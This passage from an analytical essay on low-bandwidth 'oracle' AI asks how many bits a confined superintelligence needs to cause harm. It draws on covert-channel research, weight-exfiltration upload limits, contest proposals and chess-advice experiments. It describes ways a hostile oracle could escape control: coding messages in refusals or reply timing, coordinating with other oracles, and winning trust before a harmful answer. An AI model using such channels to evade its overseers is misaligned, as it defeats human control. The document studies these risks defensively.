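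He then considered replacing every oracle that failed to answer with a newly trained one, which would presumably have different goals. But he wondered whether the new oracles might carry on the old ones' plan, expecting that whichever oracle eventually got out would reward the rest.

Fischer agreed that the channel was there. He thought the total could be well over a kilobyte if the oracle tricked people into asking more questions, or into relaxing the tests whenever it kept silent. But he found it reassuring that the plan would take so much coordination. Different oracles would all have to predict which problems people could solve by other means, because an oracle that claims to have no answer when one plainly exists gives itself away, and its users can scrap or retrain it.

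Neither of them gave a reason for choosing a kilobyte in particular. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so at one bit per question it takes 8,000 questions, or more than two years at ten a day. It could encode an English essay of 1,300 words, which is long enough to persuade, but users would see only a record of which questions went unanswered, and only an accomplice with the right code could turn that record into text. Without an accomplice, the oracle's refusals to answer would still have direct effects. If the questions are about research, the oracle has decided 8,000 times whether a line of work gets help. That seems to me a much more believable way to change the world than a coded message, and it would work without persuading anyone.

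Another commenter in the same discussion thought that even one bit could be too many, depending on how chaos and quantum randomness work. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference can grow until it determines whether a storm forms months later. A superintelligence that could predict this would choose "yes" or "no" for its effect on the storm. Nobody knows whether such prediction is physically possible, but even if it is, the m-fold bound still applies to the oracle's one bit.

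### Which limits can users defend?

One entry in Armstrong's *Contest* proposed asking the oracle to suppose it was malevolent and name the smallest number of bits, rounded to a few significant figures, with which it could inflict significant harm on humanity. The entrant hoped this would give an upper limit for safe answers, and reasoned that if the oracle lied, people would probably not want to read any of its answers anyway.

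One contest entry proposed asking the oracle how many bits it would need to cause harm, but its users couldn't tell if it lied. A hostile oracle has every reason to name a large number so that its users relax the limit, and an honest one might name a large number because it is true. A small number is more useful, since a hostile oracle gains little by asking for a tighter limit. Nobody could check either reply without risking the harm, so there is also no obvious way to reward the oracle for accuracy. The reply also takes up bits. Giving a number below a million to two significant figures takes almost nine bits, so if eight bits were enough to cause harm, the question would already be too dangerous to ask. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* does not list the entry among the prizewinners. Other entries asked for advice in "X characters or less" and left X open.

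Armstrong's own sample question for the contest is a better guide. He would give the oracle a list of his friends and ask which of them will surprise him most in the next two weeks. He argues that the risk is low because the oracle has only "three bits or so" to work with, enough to choose among about eight friends, and because none of them is particularly important to the world. The second reason is stronger, since choosing among eight heads of government would also take three bits, and a bad choice could matter a great deal.

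A limit of about 20 bits is defensible if persuasive text is the only concern. It allows three or four words, or a list of about a million possible answers, which determined people could read in full. From there to a few hundred bits, a limit is safe only if no very short argument can persuade people, and there is no evidence either way. At a thousand bits and above, the persuasion experiments show that arguments can work. No limit protects against wrong answers or prearranged signals, because one bit can be enough to cause harm. Users who want to rely on a limit therefore need to specify first what they will do with the answer and who else will see it.

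## What does computer security's work on covert channels show?

The m-fold bound assumes that the oracle can send only its answer, but an oracle may also be able to choose when or whether to reply. One commenter on *Contest* wondered how hackers get more information through a restricted stream of bits. Computer security researchers have worked on this question since the early 1970s.

### The confinement problem

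*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, as a company might when it rents payroll software. The program may do its job badly, which the customer can detect from the wrong results, or it may leak the data to the program's owner, usually without leaving evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

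Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the program's owner can read later. Others are harder to spot, such as a program switching between heavy calculation and reading from disk so that its owner, using another program on the same machine, can watch the machine speed up and slow down. Even if the effect is tiny and other users' work mostly hides it, a suitable encoding will get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

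A program can leak data through the bill for its use, which is the leak that most resembles an oracle's answer. The program's owner has to receive the bill, and the program can hide data in the amount. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures. He called the bill a legitimate channel because the owner is supposed to see it, and kept the term "covert channel" for paths that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Restricting an oracle to a fixed list of answers, like restricting the form of the bill, limits the legitimate channel but leaves the covert ones unchanged.

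Lampson's remedy was to let the customer decide in advance everything that goes into both kinds of channel. Alice can't decide the oracle's answer in advance, since she would then have no reason to ask, but she can decide everything else, including the time of the reply. Lampson warned that enforcing such a rule might be demanding, and he suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much the covert channels can carry. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. So although Alice can count the answers on her list exactly, she can only estimate how much other information gets out.

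### Storage channels and timing channels

Later researchers used "covert channel" more broadly and distinguished storage channels from timing channels. The definitions in Moskowitz and Kang's *Covert Channels* (1994) fit an oracle well. In a storage channel, the replies can differ but all take the same time. In a timing channel, the reply is always the same, and only its arrival time carries information. An oracle that says yes or no at exactly noon has a storage channel, and one that can only print "done" has a timing channel. An oracle that can say yes or no at any time has what Moskowitz and Kang call a mixed channel.

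The distinction between storage and timing channels is mostly practical. Gligor (1993) notes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, that the two do not differ fundamentally in theory. One of his storage channels uses the rule that a computer will not delete a folder with files in it. A program with access to secrets puts a file in a folder or takes it out, and a second program without access tries to delete the folder. Each success or failure gives the second program one bit. In one of his timing channels, the two programs agree on a series of moments, and at each one the sender keeps the processor busy to signal a 1 or leaves it idle to signal a 0.

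### How much leakage did the US military accept?

The US Department of Defense (1985) published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for judging the security of computer systems. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three threshold rates. The table adds how much data would leak in a day at each rate, and how long it would take to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key.

| Rate | The Orange Book's advice | Leaked in a day | Time to leak the key |
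|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" | About 1.1 megabytes | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 86,400 bits, or 10.8 kilobytes | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 0.1 bits per second | Administrators should be able to monitor anything faster | 8,640 bits, or about 1.1 kilobytes | 43 minutes |

The stated reasons for the thresholds have little to do with the damage a leak could do. Many computer terminals at the time ran at about 100 bits per second, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as an ordinary device could print them. The 1-bit threshold was chosen because many slow channels were built deep into a system's design and would be expensive to reduce. Monitoring was meant to let administrators notice and deal with a serious leak. A channel just under 1 bit per second is acceptable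 under the guideline, but it could leak more than 300 of these keys in a day. Even the lowest threshold allows about a kilobyte a day, the amount Fischer's commenter thought might be enough for an oracle to conquer the world.

Gligor writes that the two lower thresholds "are not justified based on any specific policy", and he gives two examples to show that the right limit depends on the secret. The first is an archive of up to 10,000 classified satellite photographs of crops, each of about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 photographs an hour, less than 0.2% of the archive. He considers this threat negligible, since anyone using the channel for that long would probably be caught. The second example is a system that generates 64-bit keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. At only 0.1 bits per second, a key would leak in under 11 minutes and be exposed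 for most of the session. He suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, one five-millionth of the rate he would accept for the photographs.

### When a short message is enough

A deeper problem with the thresholds is that they all limit a rate. A channel is usually measured by its capacity, the most bits per unit of time that it can carry reliably in the long run. Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity is not enough to judge the danger, and they show this with a channel whose capacity is zero. The first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits therefore takes 2^n − 1 ticks, and the average rate, n / (2^n − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Yet the channel makes no errors, and it delivers a 4-bit message in 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, 10 bits take 17 minutes, 20 bits take 12 days and 30 bits take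 34 years. The channel is far too slow for stealing an archive, but it can send the number of one of 32 plans, which needs only 5 bits, in 31 seconds.

The small message criterion is a proposed supplement to capacity. The designer states how long a message the system may leak, in what time, and how accurately. Accuracy matters because some messages survive errors better than others. A persuasive letter still works with a few typing mistakes, but an encryption key with several wrong digits may be useless.

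For an oracle, the criterion is the more natural of the two measures, because Alice is worried about one bad answer far more than about a steady flow. She might decide that she can tolerate at most 5 bits a week. One question a week with a list of 32 answers just meets this limit, provided that the answer is the only thing that varies. (A weekly limit says nothing about what the oracle could do over several years, and small answers do add up.)

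### Why the number of outputs matters more than the average leak

Alice also needs to know what somebody can do with a leak of a given size. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed that the usual measure of a leak, the average amount of information it reveals, can be badly misleading. His examples use secrets of different lengths, so suppose the secret is a random string of 64 bits.

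Two programs can leak similar amounts of a 64-bit secret on average but differ greatly in how likely a spy is to learn all of it. One program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise prints 1. It leaks about 8.2 bits on average. The other always prints the last nine bits, so it is slightly worse by the usual measure, average leakage. But the first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second leaves a spy with one chance in 2^55 of guessing the rest.

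Smith therefore measures the threat directly, as the chance that a spy guesses the secret correctly in one try. Call this chance V before the spy sees any output. A simple limit follows from his definitions. For any one output, the chance that this output appears *and* that the spy's best guess is right can't be more than V, because the guess had at most a chance of V of being right in the first place. Adding this up over all m possible outputs gives:

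chance of guessing after seeing the output ≤ m × V

If a program has m possible outputs, seeing the output makes a guess at the secret at most m times as likely to succeed. Both of Smith's example programs reach this limit. The program that sometimes prints the whole secret has 2^61 + 1 possible outputs, which gives the guess about a one in eight chance of success. The other program has 512 possible outputs, which gives a chance of one in 2^55. The same limit applies to Eve's guess at Armstrong's six-digit key.

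This is the same m-fold bound, derived by people studying leaks rather than oracles. Here it limits what an accomplice can learn, whereas the earlier version limits the chance of disaster when Alice acts on an answer.

### Hidden bits in a yes or no

Suppose Alice gives her oracle a minute to answer a yes/no question, and someone can tell in which of the 60 seconds the reply arrived. The oracle can then send 2 × 60 = 120 different signals, which carry up to log2(120), or about 6.9 bits. If it may also refuse to answer, it has three possible responses instead of two.

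| What an observer can tell apart | Possible signals | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, at a fixed time | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or a refusal, at a fixed time | 3 | About 1.6 |
| Yes or no, in any of 60 seconds | 120 | About 6.9 |
| Yes, no or a refusal, in any of 60 seconds | 180 | About 7.5 |
| One of 32 answers, in any of 60 seconds | 1,920 | About 10.9 |
| Yes or no, at any tenth of a second within an hour | 72,000 | About 16.1 |

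An oracle that can choose both one of 32 answers and the second in which it replies can thus send more than twice the 5 bits that Alice meant to allow, but not all of the extra bits are as dangerous as those in the answer. The timing has no effect if nobody notices it. It matters if an accomplice has a code for it, if another computer system reacts to it, or if Alice takes a slow yes for a hesitant one. Alice would know about only the last of these, if any.

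The simplest remedy is a fixed reply time. A small separate program collects the oracle's answer and displays it at noon, however early the oracle finished. This is Lampson's remedy applied to timing. The program also needs a rule for when the oracle hasn't finished by noon. If it displays "no answer", there are three possible outputs. If it displays "no", there are still only two, and a hostile oracle gains nothing by staying silent, because it could have answered "no" itself. But then Alice can't distinguish a considered "no" from a crash, and an honest oracle has no way to say that it doesn't know.

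### Why did engineers seldom close these channels?

Engineers knew about fixed delays but still left most covert channels partly open, mainly to keep systems fast. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the channels would impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". For timing channels, he suggested letting each program see only a virtual clock that depends on its own activity. But he was unsure whether this could work, because the people using the programs can look at a clock on the wall.

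Moskowitz and Kang worked out the cost in one case. A database keeps several copies of a record, and an update goes through only if all 15 parties vote for it. A spy with access to secrets can signal to an accomplice by voting an update down. The designers can drown out the signal by making every party reject updates at random, but honest users then have to keep trying. The formulas in the paper give the following results:

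| Chance that each party rejects at random | What the spy can send per attempt | Average attempts for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | About 0.15 bits | About 5 |
| 20% | About 0.03 bits | About 28 |

The spy's rate never reaches zero, and the database is hardly usable by the time the rate is low. Some other measures had smaller drawbacks. Gligor reports that "fuzzy time", which randomizes the clock that programs can see, reduced one system's performance by only 5–6%. Dummy programs that create noise could cut a typical channel's rate by up to about three quarters, though they also slowed the machine.

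Monitoring was another option. Auditors could sometimes tell that somebody had used a channel, but not what the message said, because the sender could encrypt it first. Gligor adds that they could not distinguish a real message from noise unless the record was all zeros or all ones. Alice would have the same trouble with a log of her oracle's reply times, because a 43-second delay could come from either a hard question or a coded message.

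Timing channels are probably easier to close in an oracle than this history suggests. The engineers had to protect machines that many people shared and that had to respond quickly. An oracle that answers one question a day can have a computer to itself, and its answer can be held until a fixed time, such as noon. That delay would be a nuisance in a chatbot, but it matters little for advice on which research project to fund.

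But the engineers' opponents were human programmers, and a superintelligent oracle might find channels that none of them thought of, which Alice's fixed reply time might not close. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that a computer could make ordinary components act as a radio, but they give more weight to flaws in the software used for isolation. When they searched a public database of security flaws, every major isolation product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They call for research on how much an AI can communicate while security stays at its maximum, and for attention to every side channel through which it might reach untrained staff.

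### Limits on outgoing data

AI developers now limit outgoing data to protect a much larger secret, a model's weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed restricting how much data can leave the data centre where the weights are stored. If the only cable out carries 100 gigabytes a day, even a thief with full control of the computers inside needs ten days to steal a one-terabyte model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used such limits since 2025.

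Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, point out that customers' answers leave through the same cable, so a developer can't set the limit below the amount of data it has to send them. They roughly estimate that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte, so a limit alone would delay a thief by about one day. A commenter on their post put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting the text per data centre, which leads to much the same conclusion.

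They propose compressing the text before it leaves. Computers usually store English at eight bits per character, about eight times Shannon's estimate of its information content. A nearly perfect compressor could therefore cut the traffic to about an eighth, and the developer could lower the limit by the same factor. The thief would then need about eight days. But thieves can also compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking weights by a factor of 16 to 100, which would cut the eight days to half a day or less. Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and limiting uploads would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. That seems reasonable for a measure that mainly gives defenders more time to notice a theft.

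### When the secret is a plan

Limits on outgoing data help protect a model's weights because the weights are so large. At the Orange Book's 1 bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a plan written in a hundred characters of ordinary English would take less than two minutes. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out from systems that fail only if information keeps flowing fast enough. An oracle with a plan is the first kind, so a daily allowance that would stop a thief from stealing weights could let the whole plan out on the first day.

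Defenders also know the size of the weights, so they can calculate how much of the model could have leaked by a given date. They can't do this for a plan because they don't know its length, just as nobody knows the length of the shortest harmful message.

More importantly, a thief can't use the weights until he receives them, but a plan may not have to leave the box. The oracle can carry it out through Alice, who follows the answer without learning its purpose. In Lampson's terms, this is closer to a program that does its job badly than to one that leaks. He saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program itself, though the customer would at least have the wrong results as evidence. Gwern's users would not have had that evidence, because the database that let their oracle out was a reasonable choice.

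## How much useful work can a few bits do?

Yampolskiy would ask a confined superintelligence "safe questions", which a human could answer without its help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she thinks they are equally likely to succeed. She asks the AI which to try first. If it names the wrong one, humanity still gets its cure, but three years later. Yampolskiy compares the AI to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test. A group of experts could also review each question before anyone asks it.

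One critic could not see how anybody would construct such a question for a case that matters. (The critic also expected a determined superintelligence to make people want to relax the rules bit by bit.)

To test the first objection, suppose exactly one of the two cures works. Finding it by trying them in random order takes 4.5 years on average. An honest answer cuts this to three years, and a hostile answer raises it to six. One bit can therefore save or waste a year and a half. The saving is worth having but modest for a superintelligence.

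The benefit is much larger if the scientist has 32 candidates and only one works. Testing them one at a time in random order would take 49.5 years on average, while an honest five-bit answer gets her the cure in three. A hostile answer delays her by only a year and a half on average, because she tests one wrong cure and then carries on with the other 31. People could still find the cure without the AI, as Yampolskiy requires, but it would take half a century. Some important questions are therefore safe to ask, provided that a wrong answer wastes one test and does no other harm.

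### What the contest entrants would ask

Many entries to Armstrong's *Contest* have this form. In "Bug Finder", the oracle points to the most serious bug in a program. Each possible answer pairs a location in the code with a type of bug, and the entrant suggests four types: off-by-one errors, buffer overflows, insecure cryptography and "other". A program of ten million lines has 40 million possible answers, or about 25 bits. Experts search the chosen location for that type of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find. Existing fault-finding software could shorten the list beforehand. If it ruled out 99% of the lines, the oracle would need only about 19 bits.

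In "Plan Criticism", people start with a plan for building a safe AI and list lines of thought about what might be wrong with it. The oracle picks one, and people pick another at random. They spend equal time on both and judge which was more useful to think about. Picking from a list of 1,000 takes just under 10 bits.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* names William_S, for "Plan Criticism", and Wei Dai as joint winners of the $350 prize for low-bandwidth oracles. Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The oracle would answer with geographic coordinates and a kind of place, such as "basement" or "browser history". Investigators would look there, and search the suspects more intrusively if they found enough evidence.

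The table compares these entries with three others. Most of the list sizes are only illustrations, since few entrants gave one.

| Entry | What the oracle names | Bits | How people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Criticism | One of 1,000 lines of thought | Just under 10 | They pursue it alongside a random one |
| Overlooked Comment | One of a million forum comments | About 20 | Judges score it among random comments, without knowing which is which |
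| Bug Finder | One of ten million lines and one of four bug types | About 25 | Experts search that line |
| Predicting crime | A ten-metre square and one of eight kinds of place | About 45 | Investigators search there |
| Ranking experiments | The ten best of a million experiments | About 180 | Experts rank three random experiments after people have run them |
| Evacuation! | Any combination of 1,000 neighbourhoods | 1,000 | They add up the costs and benefits of the evacuation |

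Some of these answers are large. "Evacuation!" lets the oracle name any set of neighbourhoods that might face a natural disaster, which takes one bit per neighbourhood. The full answer contains about as much information as the 200-word messages that changed people's political opinions. If the oracle could name at most three neighbourhoods, it would need only 27 bits.

"Plan Criticism" seems a much better model than the other winner, the crime question. People wrote all 1,000 of its options, and a bad choice wastes some of their time. The crime question has about 40 trillion possible answers, too many for anyone to vet, and the m-fold bound guarantees nothing unless a random answer is almost perfectly safe. The oracle could also do harm while telling the truth, because it would decide which of the world's criminals to expose.

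Armstrong turned down a dozen questions from one participant, such as which global risk people neglect, because they didn't include a list of possible answers. But a list is not enough if nobody can check the answer. Another participant proposed asking whether to release an AI whose makers were already convinced it was safe. The answer takes only one bit, but a commenter warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit," and saw no obvious way to reward the oracle for judging correctly.

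### Lists that people can check but not search

One entrant wanted the oracle to guess the forgotten passwords of bitcoin wallets, whose owners would pay for the service. Somebody asked why people who could give the oracle a list of passwords would not try them all. They should if the list is short, but an oracle is useful when people can check one candidate and not all of them. An expert who spent ten seconds on each of ten million lines of code would need about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. Examining one line that the oracle had named might take an afternoon.

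The oracle can help by giving only part of the answer, because each bit halves the number of candidates left. Suppose a password has 2^60 possibilities and a computer can try a billion per second. Trying them all would take nearly 37 years. Ten bits from the oracle would reduce this to 13 days, and 20 bits to 18 minutes.

A good check also limits what a hostile oracle can do. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, consider an adviser who suggests inputs to a mathematical function whose output is the user's payoff. If the user can easily calculate the output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of her time. They contrast this with designing a cheap bridge that must survive a stress test in a simulation. A hostile adviser would suggest changes to the design that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw.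 The bridge can pass the test and still be dangerous in some way that the test doesn't cover, whereas trying a password shows whether it opens the wallet.

### Finding a solution with yes/no questions

People can also use yes/no answers to find a solution that nobody has put on a list. The standard example in computer science is assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true.

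Suppose a factory manager has three machines, A, B and C. At least one of A and B must run, A cannot run without C, and B and C cannot run together. She asks an oracle four questions:

| Question | Answer | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Does any plan obey all the rules? | Yes | Continues |
| Does any such plan have A on? | Yes | Turns A on |
| Does any such plan have A and B on? | No | Leaves B off |
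| Does any such plan have A on, B off and C on? | Yes | Turns C on |

She now has a complete plan, and can check it against the three rules in a few seconds. With n machines she needs n + 1 questions, one to establish that a plan exists and one for each machine. For 100 machines that is 101 questions, although there are about 10^30 possible plans. A computer that tried a billion plans per second would need 40 trillion years to go through them all. (Ordinary software solves many such puzzles far faster than this, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.)

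The final check catches some lies but not others. If the plan breaks a rule, the manager knows that at least one answer was false. If the oracle falsely says that no plan exists, she can't prove otherwise. If it falsely says that no plan has A on, its later answers can lead her to run B alone, which also obeys all the rules. So the oracle can choose among valid plans without her noticing.

The same method works for anything a computer can check, including mathematical proofs. People could ask whether a theorem has a proof of at most 10,000 bits that begins with a 0, then ask about each later bit in turn. In principle, yes/no answers can produce new proofs and designs. But a 10,000-bit proof takes about 10,000 answers, which together carry as much information as a long text.

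Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that people can split into parts, so they can verify each answer before asking for the next. The manager's questions don't qualify because she cannot verify a "yes" until she has the whole plan. A ten-step chemical synthesis would qualify if chemists could test the product of each step before asking about the next.

### How much better is the best of a million?

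Many questions have better and worse answers rather than a single right one. Suppose the options on a list are worth 100 on average, and their values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them are worth between 80 and 120. The table shows what an oracle gains on average by always picking the best option. It also shows the gain for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few options are worth far more than the rest. The average there is also 100, but the least valuable option is worth 50, and options above any given value are four times as common as options above twice that value.

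| Bits | Options | Best option, in standard deviations above the mean (normal) | Its value (normal) | Its value (heavy-tailed) | Most that a hostile choice can multiply the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 111 | 133 | 2 times |
| 5 | 32 | 2.1 | 141 | About 500 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 165 | About 2,800 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.9 | 197 | About 91,000 | About a million times |

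When values are normally distributed, the first few bits provide much of the benefit. The gain grows only roughly with the square root of the number of bits, because very good options are rare under a bell curve. Going from 5 bits to 20 raises the value of the best option by about 40%, but it raises the m-fold bound on the risk by a factor of more than 32,000, so a cautious user would stop after the first few bits.

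Heavy tails make longer lists much more attractive, because the value of the best option doubles with every two extra bits. Research projects and new companies probably look more like this than like a bell curve. (A few lucky lists pull the averages up, and half of all lists with a million options have nothing worth more than about 62,000.) The bound on the risk still grows faster, quadrupling with every two extra bits. The value and the risk bound grow equally fast only in the extreme case where one option has all the value, as with the 32 cancer cures. A list that includes projects with enormous benefits may well also include some that could do enormous damage.

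These figures assume that the oracle judges every option perfectly. If its estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true values, the gain under a bell curve is half as large. Its choice from 1,024 options is then about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which a perfect judge could achieve with a list of 12. People also don't choose at random, and if their own estimates were as good as the oracle's, they could get the same 1.6 without it. Long lists may also be worse than the calculation assumes, because people tend to write down their best ideas first.

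### A few good moves in chess

Chess lets us measure directly how much a little advice helps, because computer programs play it far better than people and every game has a clear result. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had a chess program play both sides at a rating of 1500, the level of a human player past the beginner stage. A helper with a rating of 3190, stronger than the world champion, could replace a few of White's moves. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and each figure is an average over a million games.

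| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One strong move at a random moment | 0.51 |
| Five strong moves at random moments | 0.59 |
| One strong move at a well-chosen moment | 0.71 |
| Two strong moves at well-chosen moments | 0.82 |

A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes around 5 bits. Choosing when to intervene takes about 5 more in a 40-move game. Roughly ten bits thus raised the score from 0.51 to 0.71, and nearly all of the gain came from the timing. At each turn, the helper estimated how much a strong move would improve the final result, and it intervened only if it did not expect a better opportunity later.

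Letting an oracle speak only at times fixed in advance closes its timing channel and makes it safer. But judging by these figures, a helper restricted this way is almost useless if it can give only a single move. The user could instead decide when to ask, but she may not recognize the moments that matter.

The helper in these games was honest, and the player it helped was a program. Human players with the same rating gain less from a good position, so Keren subtracts 0.08 to get a rough estimate of 0.63 for a person who receives one well-timed move.

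*Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, by Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, describes a small study that gave engine help to people. In it, 24 strong Spanish players, rated between 2100 and 2500, played two-game matches against opponents they could not identify. Some played unaided, some could use an engine throughout, and some could consult one three times per game. Each consultation gave them the best move and an evaluation of the position.

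The players with unlimited help won every game except one, which they drew. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*, by Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García, reports that those with three consultations found the help useful but not a sizable advantage. They generally found the evaluation more useful than the move, which confused them without the follow-up moves that justified it. Some saved their consultations until they felt the opponent was getting the better position. These are the players' impressions after a few games, not measured scores, and all of them expected to use the help much better after 200 or 300 games. Still, the impressions fit the idea that a bare answer is less useful to someone who then has to continue alone.

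The players also trusted the engine completely. One of them misheard a move, said aloud that he doubted it, and played it anyway. An oracle's users might also act on answers they doubt, and the random-answer risk rests on the assumption that they would.

A helper can sometimes do better by adapting its advice to the person who receives it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) uses a form of team chess called "hand and brain", in which the stronger partner names only a type of piece and the weaker one chooses the move. There are six types of piece, so each hint carries at most 2.6 bits. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he gives hints to a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better. An oracle limited to a few bits likewise has to predict what its user will do with them, and a hostile oracle could use the same skill to do harm.

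Miller and colleagues proposed a chess experiment to study hostile advice. A player would get an adviser who wants her either to win or to lose, and she would know only the odds of each. The odds would be bad enough that always obeying the adviser would be worse than always ignoring it. They suggested training computer programs to play all the parts, then measuring how likely a friendly adviser must be before the player starts to listen. They also wanted to vary the length of the messages, which would directly measure how much help the player loses when answers are limited and how much harm the limit prevents. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reports on an informal game with one honest and two deceptive human advisers, but they could explain their recommendations, so the game did not test short answers.

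A simpler example from Miller and colleagues shows when it makes sense to follow an adviser who is probably hostile. A prize is behind one of N doors, and the player may open only one. She wins with probability 1/N if she guesses, and whenever the adviser is friendly if she follows the advice, so she should follow it if the adviser's chance of being friendly is greater than 1/N. With 1,000 doors, a 0.2% chance of a friendly adviser is enough to double her chance of winning.

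This works only because the wrong doors are empty. In another version, the player opens two doors in turn, and the adviser suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize and another a small one. Without traps, a friendly adviser can prove itself by suggesting the great prize first, because a hostile one would never give that away. But suppose one door hides a trap that works only on the second turn and does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser would then give up the prize to win the player's trust. So an oracle's good record on harmless questions is little reason to trust it with a dangerous one.

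### What nobody put on the list

An oracle that picks from a list cannot suggest anything better than the best option on it. People can add "none of these" as one more possible answer, but if the oracle chose it, they would learn only that the list is poor, not what is missing. One contest entrant first wanted a counterfactual oracle to predict the text of a book or screenplay that would win public support for longevity research. The entrant then suggested a version for a low-bandwidth oracle, in which people commission several screenplays and the oracle ranks them. This would keep the oracle from hiding subversive messages in the text, but the entrant admitted that the result might have less impact.

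Short answers can produce new designs if the oracle may combine items from a list, but the number of possible answers grows quickly. Another entrant proposed giving the oracle a list of chemical elements and compounds and asking it for a recipe of up to seven ingredients, with percentages, for a new material to patent and auction. If there are 1,000 substances and the percentages are whole numbers, choosing among just the seven-ingredient recipes takes about 87 bits. Nobody could vet every possible recipe. A commenter also pointed out that the oracle might do best by inventing something so dangerous that governments would bid against each other to keep it from their rivals.

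Explanations are harder still to fit into a few bits. A late entry to the contest suggested a partial substitute. Given a design for a safe AI, the oracle would search a collection of existing papers and forum posts and highlight up to three paragraphs that together come closest to identifying the design's most serious flaw. It could also attach a label from a fixed set, such as "this is just an analogy". In a collection of 100 million paragraphs, highlighting one takes about 27 bits and highlighting three takes about 77. The entrant reasoned that an unforeseen flaw will probably resemble a problem people have met before, and that no single person can keep all those past problems in mind. The oracle would have no relevant paragraph to highlight if the flaw were of an entirely new kind.

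## How should an answerer that can only pick from a list be rewarded?

Alice could use the same list of a thousand company names to ask which share will rise most, fall most or move least. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat a question as having two parts, the list and the reward. Any words Alice adds are at most a hint, because the oracle picks the name it expects her to score highest.

Alice doesn't have to spell out the scoring if the oracle is clever enough to guess it. In *Contest*, for example, Armstrong asks which friend will surprise him most over the next two weeks. He decides who did at the end of that time, and he hopes to learn from the oracle's answer what he means by "surprise".

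Whoever asks the question needs a way to score the answer before the episode ends, and the contest rules required entrants to supply a scoring method. One entry asked for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and offered a short list of known explanations. The list was good, but nobody could determine within a reasonable time which answer should be rewarded.

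### Rewarding by rank

For shares, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward based on how the chosen company turns out to rank. With m companies on the list, and r(o) as the final rank of the company o that the oracle picked, the reward is:

R(o) = (m − r(o)) / (m − 1)

With 1,000 shares, the oracle earns 999/999 = 1 for picking the best performer, 998/999 for the second best, about 0.90 for the hundredth and 0 for the worst. A random pick earns 0.5 on average. Since only the order counts, the oracle gains nothing if the whole market rises or crashes. But it gains as much when rival companies fall behind as when its own pick pulls ahead.

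The formula looks like a plain translation of "Which share will do best?", but it isn't quite that. Suppose three of the 1,000 shares have these prospects:

| Share | What may happen | Average rank reward | Chance of coming first | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Gains 5% and ranks 200th, for certain | 0.80 | 0% | 5% |
| Volatile | Even chance of gaining 30% (20th) or losing 10% (800th) | 0.59 | 0% | 10% |
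| Long shot | 10% chance of gaining 200% (1st), otherwise loses 15% (900th) | 0.19 | 10% | 6.5% |

Under the rank reward, the oracle names the steady share. If Alice rewarded it only for naming the winner, it would name the long shot. If she rewarded it by percentage gain, it would name the volatile share, which an investor would probably want. All three answers are honest, and Alice's reward formula determines which one she gets.

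Armstrong's own example shows how easily the reward can fail to match the question. He asks which company will gain most over the week, then ranks the companies at the end of the month. If he ranks them by the month's gains, the oracle will pick the best share for the month, not the week.

### Comparing the choice with a random one

Alice can rank shares because the stock exchange publishes every price, but she can't rank 1,000 research projects this way without funding them all. If she funds only the one the oracle picks and it is fairly successful, a judge has no other results to compare it with and can't tell whether it was the best on the list or merely average.

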